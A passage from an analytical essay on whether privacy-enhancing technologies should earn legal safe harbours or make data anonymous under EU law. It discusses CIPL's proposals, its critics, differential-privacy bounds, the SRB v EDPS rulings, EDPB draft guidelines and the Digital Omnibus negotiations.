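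Participants also criticised some of the measures that CIPL favours. They warned that companies can use sandboxes to make invasive systems look legitimate, and that transparency can itself become privacy washing if nobody verifies or enforces it. A working group that included an adviser from the ICO discussed organisations that cite PETs as a reason to refuse people access to their own data, so the concern extends to people who work for a regulator. These are mostly summaries of expert discussions, and they don't show how common such abuses are.

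Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024) make a more fundamental objection in *You Still See Me*. They argue that even PETs that work exactly as promised can increase surveillance by making new combinations of data possible. For example, in 2018 Mastercard sold customer data to Google so that Google could learn whether online advertisements led to purchases in shops. Google said that encryption prevented each company from seeing the other's identifiable customer information. Without that protection, security concerns and commercial rivalry might have stopped the exchange.

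The objection applies to the strongest part of CIPL's case. The same tools that let hospitals pool data they would otherwise keep apart also let companies follow shoppers from a website into a store. The tools hide the underlying records in both cases, but whether the outcome is good depends on what the data is used for.

Yew and colleagues add that PETs can make it harder to hold anyone responsible. With homomorphic encryption, a cloud provider can argue that it never saw personal data. With federated learning, a phone's owner might become legally responsible for processing her own data, because the training takes place on her device. A model can also affect people whose data was never collected. Yew and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred from a remark about a "hook turn", an unusual traffic manoeuvre used in Melbourne, that the writer probably lived there.

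They do not reject PETs. They approve of a Boston wage-gap study in which employers contributed pay data through multi-party computation, because everyone knew in advance which data the researchers would use and what they would calculate. They propose attaching conditions to legal exemptions. A company that benefits from an exemption for anonymised data would owe a duty to everyone its system affects, including people who are not in the data. They also suggest asking whether a design gives individuals meaningful protection given the system's purpose, and they support a higher standard of proof when a company cites privacy to withhold data from a regulator.

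The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American civil-liberties group, takes a position closer to CIPL's. Its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2022), a submission to the White House that predates both CIPL papers, supports PETs and asks for more federal research money. It does not mention safe harbours or the surveillance objection.

EPIC, however, wants the government to prioritise differential privacy over older methods such as removing names and addresses, which it says do not work. It cites the US Census Bureau's finding that an attacker could re-identify 52 million people by combining published 2010 census data with commercial databases. A safe harbour that treated every tool sold as a PET alike would ignore this difference in effectiveness.

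CIPL's papers partly answer the critics by saying that no PET is a "silver bullet" and that organisations often need to combine PETs. This addresses tools that fail, but not tools that work well and are used for a bad purpose.

CIPL also says that PETs belong inside a wider accountability programme. A serious risk assessment there could stop a harmful project, but the company carries out the assessment itself, and the Dagstuhl participants warned that such reviews often come after the main design decisions. CIPL's position is also circular, because it wants accountability programmes to prevent the misuse of PETs and wants regulators to accept PETs as evidence of accountability. A regulator that accepted this evidence without examining what the PETs were used for would be open to the privacy washing that the critics describe.

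CIPL's 2025 advice on legal rights better addresses one complaint, because a company that followed it could not use a PET as an excuse to ignore people's requests.

### Could a safe harbour depend on measured protection?

Differential privacy is the best candidate, because epsilon limits what an attacker can learn. Consider a membership inference attack, an attempt to find out whether a particular person's record is in the data. If the attacker begins with even odds, then after seeing the result

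P(person is in the data) ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At an epsilon of 0.1 the limit is 52%, barely better than guessing. At 1 it is 73%, at 2 it is 88%, and at 8 it is 99.97%. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually do less well. A regulator could still decide how much certainty is acceptable and set a legal maximum for epsilon on that basis.

Choosing the limit would be difficult. An epsilon of 1 per person is practical for a hospital that publishes large counts, but it would exclude even VaultGemma, which has an epsilon of 2 per text sequence. A limit of 8 would admit more AI models but guarantee almost no privacy. The limit would probably have to vary with the sensitivity of the data and the use.

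Epsilon alone is also not enough. The Dagstuhl participants mentioned companies that reset their privacy budget, the total epsilon they allow themselves. Because epsilons add up, the rule would have to cover each person's total over time. A low epsilon also gives little protection if hundreds of employees can read the raw data. NIST's pyramid of factors to check has epsilon as the small block at the top and exposure during data collection as the large one at the bottom.

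Other PETs have no equivalent number. Regulators could ask independent experts to attack a federated or synthetic-data system, but a failed attack shows only that the methods those experts tried did not work. CIPL (2025) still listed how to measure risk "accurately and usefully" among the open challenges from its roundtable with IEEE.

The "privacy card" that one Dagstuhl group proposed would be a good starting point. A company would state which threat it is addressing, which PET it uses and how much the tool reduces the threat, in enough detail for others to check. The group listed four ways a claim can fail: the tool addresses the wrong threat, the company exaggerates the protection, the software contains errors, or the settings are too weak. An auditor could test for each before the company received any legal benefit.

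A narrow safe harbour along these lines seems feasible for differential privacy. It should cover only liability for revealing someone's data, so that a company would remain responsible for discrimination, an unlawful purpose or collecting data it had no right to collect. Waiving fines would also be fairer than waiving compensation, because people harmed by a leak would still be paid. The €100,000 tool in the earlier example would fail the audit and so would not qualify for the safe harbour.

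The main drawback of audits is that they would add to costs that small companies already struggle to meet, so the benefit could go to the large technology firms that adopted PETs first. Public money for shared testing tools would reduce those firms' advantage.

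## Whether data treated with these technologies should still count as personal data

CIPL wants regulators to stop treating some data protected by PETs as personal data. This is its most consequential request, because a safe harbour only limits what a company pays when something goes wrong, while the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. A company can share anonymous data, keep it indefinitely and send it to any country. The people it came from lose their GDPR rights to see it or have it deleted.

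CIPL said in 2023 that anonymisation lets organisations avoid high compliance costs and sometimes carry out projects that data protection law would otherwise make impossible. It also asked regulators to explain when data sent abroad is not subject to the limits on transfers of personal data.

### CIPL's rule

CIPL's 2023 paper proposes that if a PET is highly likely to protect personal data, the law should no longer treat the data as personal. CIPL is more confident about some PETs than others. It writes in its summary table that differential privacy anonymises data "to a given target", but in the main text it says this depends on the parameters. In its view, synthetic data may be anonymous if an organisation generates it so carefully that nobody is reasonably likely to identify a person from it, and homomorphic encryption may have the same practical effect as anonymisation because the data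 stays hidden throughout. CIPL lists the lack of anonymisation among the limitations of federated learning.

The rule depends on whether the technology works, but the legal test for personal data is whether anyone can identify a person from it. A trusted execution environment may keep out every intruder, but if the records inside include patients' names, they are still personal data.

"Highly likely" is also too low a standard. A tool that protects 99% of the 10,000 patients in a dataset could meet that standard and still leave 100 patients identifiable. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted in July 2026, count a dataset as anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant for every person in it.

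CIPL is right that the risk of identifying people does not have to be zero. The EDPB accepts this, and so did the UK's ICO in its 2023 guidance. It is harder to decide whose ability to identify people should count.

### An encrypted hospital record

Suppose a hospital encrypts its patients' records, keeps the only key, and sends the encrypted records to a cloud provider. The provider uses homomorphic encryption to calculate how long patients with each diagnosis stay in the hospital.

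If the records are judged from the provider's position, they are anonymous for the provider, because it sees only meaningless characters. It could process them in any country without following the GDPR's transfer rules, and the GDPR would not require it to report a theft. The hospital, which can decrypt the records, would still have to treat them as personal data.

If anyone's ability to identify patients counts, the records are personal data no matter who holds them, because the hospital has the key. The provider must then follow the GDPR even though it cannot read the records.

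The broad test gives the hospital little legal reward for using expensive encryption. The narrow test works well unless the key leaks, in which case the provider and anyone it has given copies to would hold thousands of readable medical files that nobody had required them to protect.

CIPL prefers to judge from the position of whoever holds the data. In 2023 it could cite a recent court ruling in support.

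### The Single Resolution Board case

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, arranged the sale of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to Santander in 2017. It then invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions use personal data, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte might receive their data.

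The EU's General Court annulled that decision on April 26, 2023, in part because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify the authors. CIPL took the ruling to mean that the test must be applied from the viewpoint of the organisation holding the data, including a processor (a company that handles data on another's behalf). Some readers concluded that encrypted data could be anonymous for anyone without the key. CIPL said that confirming this view would give organisations a strong reason to invest in homomorphic encryption, but acknowledged in a footnote that the EDPB disagreed with it.

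The EDPS appealed. On January 16, 2025, while the appeal was pending, the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on pseudonymisation. Under the draft, coded data remains personal if the organisation that coded it, or anyone else, could reasonably combine it with the information needed to identify people. Deleting that information makes the data anonymous only if the data also passes the ordinary test for anonymity.

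In February 2025, CIPL asked the EDPB to wait for the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, to rule, and to focus on the data holder's perspective. It objected that the draft did not mention PETs. It argued that a recipient of coded data could use PETs to show that re-identification was very unlikely, so that the data would be "effectively anonymous in their hands". CIPL also wanted the EDPB to disregard illegal methods when judging whether identification is reasonably likely, and to consider excluding coded data from people's access requests when nobody can link the data to them any more.

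Some of these complaints were fair. CIPL regretted that the EDPB was handling pseudonymisation and anonymisation separately, although the criteria largely overlap. As Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) pointed out in *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*, the EDPB had first planned to cover both together.

CIPL's objection to the rule on deleted keys is weaker. A record of a 104-year-old woman with a rare disease can identify her even after the list of names is deleted. CIPL itself wrote that clinical-trial data is sometimes detailed enough to re-identify people after their names are removed.

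noyb, a digital-rights group based in Vienna, responded to the same consultation and took the opposite side. It supported the rule that coded data remains personal after the key is deleted, and said that companies routinely exaggerate how well they have pseudonymised data. Its main example was online advertising. Firms in that market trade detailed browsing records under cookie identifiers, and many of them hold the extra information needed to work out who is who. According to noyb, they then cite pseudonymisation as a reason to refuse people's requests to see or correct their data. This is an advocacy group's experience, not a survey, but it shows what could go wrong if companies decided for themselves when their data had stopped being personal.

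### What the Court of Justice decided

On September 4, 2025, the Court of Justice set aside the General Court's ruling. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) describes two points on which the SRB lost. First, the comments expressed personal opinions, so they related to the people who wrote them. Second, the duty to inform people about who will receive their data depends on the collecting organisation's position at the time of collection. The SRB could identify the commenters at that time, so it had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could later identify them.

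The judgment was more favourable to CIPL's position on the wider principle. The Court held that coded data is not automatically personal for everyone. Its status depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify people (Inside Privacy, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*). The legal scholar Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, reads the judgment as support for a relative definition of personal data.

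A hospital that plans to share coded records with an outside laboratory must tell its patients about the sharing, even if the laboratory could never identify them. A privacy-enhancing technology may change the laboratory's duties without changing the hospital's duties to its patients.

The EDPB's draft on anonymisation builds on this judgment. Under the draft, whether data is personal for an organisation usually depends on whether that organisation can identify the people in it, but processors must take the position of the organisation they work for. In one example, a hospital sends records without identifying details to an independent research institute. If the institute decides for itself how to use the records, whether they are personal data for the institute depends on its own ability to identify patients. But if a retailer hires an agency to analyse customer records, the records are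 personal for both, because the retailer can identify its customers.

The cloud provider in the encryption example works for the hospital. Under the draft, it would hold personal data even though it has no key, and it would have to follow the GDPR's rules on security, breach reporting and transfers abroad. This would remove much of the incentive that CIPL hoped for in 2023.

It is rather odd that a provider that can read none of the data must comply with the GDPR, while an institute that can read every diagnosis may not have to. The EDPB's reason is that companies could otherwise escape the law by outsourcing their work. That is convincing for the retailer's agency, which can read the customer records, but less so for a provider that sees only encrypted text. Still, the provider's duties are a useful precaution because encryption is reversible by design. The EDPB wants organisations to consider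 whether someone could break it without the key.

The EDPB partly rejected CIPL's request to disregard illegal methods. Organisations can generally assume that people will obey the law, unless there is evidence of a real risk that they won't, such as weak enforcement or earlier breaches of similar systems. A contract that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition, although it can support technical protections. The EDPB's position is better, because patients need protection most when someone has already stolen their data.

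### Which PETs could pass

Under the EDPB's draft, data is anonymous if it meets three criteria: no combination of details in it is unique to one person, it cannot be linked with other records about the same person, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about a person from it. Data that fails any of these needs further analysis.

For the criterion on inference, the EDPB suggests that an organisation compare its output from the full dataset with its output when one person's record is removed. If someone can draw the same conclusion about that person from both outputs, the conclusion does not depend on that person's data. For example, an analyst might infer that Connor likes green because most people do, but this does not make a statistic about popular colours Connor's personal data.

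The same comparison defines differential privacy, which limits how far the two outputs can differ. This gives CIPL's claim for the technique a sound basis, but everything depends on epsilon. Suppose a hospital publishes synthetic data based on a register of people with a rare disease. Anyone who learns that a man is in the register also learns his diagnosis. If an attacker initially puts the chance at p, then after seeing the data

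P(he is in the register) ≤ p × e^ε / (1 − p + p × e^ε)

If p is 1%, an epsilon of 1 for each person limits the attacker's confidence to 2.7%, while an epsilon of 8 limits it to 97%. The EDPB counts an attack as successful only if the result is reliable enough to distinguish someone and treat them differently. A confidence of 2.7% would probably not be enough, so the data could pass that test. At an epsilon of 8, the guarantee alone is almost no evidence that an attack would fail, and the hospital would need other evidence.

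CIPL admits that differential privacy can't completely remove the risk of a leak, but this does not defeat its case, because the law tolerates an insignificant risk. Its table is misleading, though, because it presents differential privacy as anonymising data at whatever target an organisation chooses.

Synthetic data made without differential privacy has no such limit. The EDPB lists it, along with AI models, as something people could query to learn about a particular person. An attack can succeed even if it identifies only one person in a large dataset, so one near-copy of an unusual patient's record would be enough, even if the average artificial record is harmless.

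An organisation can test whether people can be re-identified from its data by attacking the data itself, but a good result may not last. The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and faster. It advises organisations to reassess their data from time to time, because anonymous data becomes personal again if the risk of re-identification grows. This is a serious problem for published synthetic data, because the organisation cannot recall the copies.

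The draft is more helpful on the legal basis for making synthetic data from health records, a difficulty CIPL raised in 2023. The EDPB presumes that the legal basis and health-data exemption for the original work also cover anonymisation if it is part of the same activity and has the same purpose. A hospital that already uses its records lawfully for a research project could then anonymise them within that project without a new justification.

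Another problem is that encryption and secure multi-party computation hide the inputs to a calculation but not the result. In an example from the EDPB, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in total, and an internal report shows that five of its six engineers earn €480,000 between them. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000, even if the individual salaries are perfectly encrypted.

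### Rare diseases and transfers abroad

The rare-disease project that Duality presented in London shows how much money and time the legal classification can save. According to Duality, approval took only six weeks because the lawyers considered the data anonymised, so the medical centres did not need data-transfer agreements. Duality was describing its own product, about five months before the EDPB's draft.

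Under that draft, the answer would probably differ between stages of the project. Each centre can identify its own patients, so their records remain personal data there. If Duality processes encrypted results on the centres' behalf, it would have to treat those results as personal data too, and the transfer rules could apply to it. The combined statistics could be anonymous for outside researchers, but a rare disease makes this harder. If six centres report a total of 14 patients and five of them publish figures that add up to 13, anyone can tell that the sixth has one patient.

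PETs can also make it easier to transfer personal data abroad, even when they don't make the data anonymous. CIPL noted in 2023 that the EDPB accepts secure multi-party computation as an effective extra safeguard for sending personal data to countries with weaker protection. In its 2025 draft guidelines on pseudonymisation, the EDPB similarly recognised that pseudonymising data can help meet the standard for transfers. CIPL welcomed this but called the conditions too strict. Companies would have to assess whether foreign authorities could obtain identifying information, even by breaking their own country's law, which CIPL said private companies can't realistically do.

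Simpler conditions would be a safer concession than declaring the data anonymous. The medical centres could share their results more easily, while patients would keep their rights and someone would still be responsible for any leak.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission tried to settle the matter with its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that would have rewritten the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the text quoted by the National Law Review, information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. This was close to what CIPL had asked of the EDPB in February.

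The proposal went beyond the Court's judgment in how it treated later recipients. For example, a company might hold browsing records that it cannot connect to anyone but may sell to an advertising firm that can. Under the Commission's text, the records would not become personal for the seller merely because a potential buyer could identify people. The EDPB instead reads the case law to mean that if a sale is reasonably likely and the buyer may have the means to identify people, the records are personal for the buyer and, indirectly, for the seller.

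A relative test, at least as the EDPB applies it, would not exempt the advertising firms that noyb complained about. A firm that uses a device code to decide which adverts someone sees distinguishes that person from others, even if it never learns their name. The Commission's change would have mattered more for companies that collect and sell data without using it to target people themselves.

The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the new definition in a joint opinion. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they argued that a definition should state what personal data is, not what it isn't, and that the proposed wording would probably increase legal uncertainty. They also objected to letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal, because this affects what the law covers. At the time, in early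 2026, the EDPB was still finalising its pseudonymisation guidelines.

In the Council of the EU, member states removed both the definition and the Commission's new power from an early compromise text. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A Council working paper proposed instead to move existing language on identifiability from the GDPR's introductory recitals into its binding articles. It also proposed that the EDPB issue an opinion on how to judge whether pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people.

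Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticised the Council's approach for giving more power to the regulators whose strict interpretations had made reform necessary. His concern about certainty is reasonable, because a company deciding whether to buy a PET would have to wait for another opinion. But assessing a PET requires technical detail that a short statutory definition cannot supply, and the Court's relative approach applies whether or not legislators write it into the GDPR.

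On October 21, 2026, the Council agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation standards, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament still had to agree its own position before the final negotiations could begin. On November 19, a broad coalition that included the French human-rights league LDH was still urging legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification, in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). The rule on processors in the EDPB's anonymisation draft, which matters most for encrypted cloud computing, could also still change following the consultation that closed on October 30.
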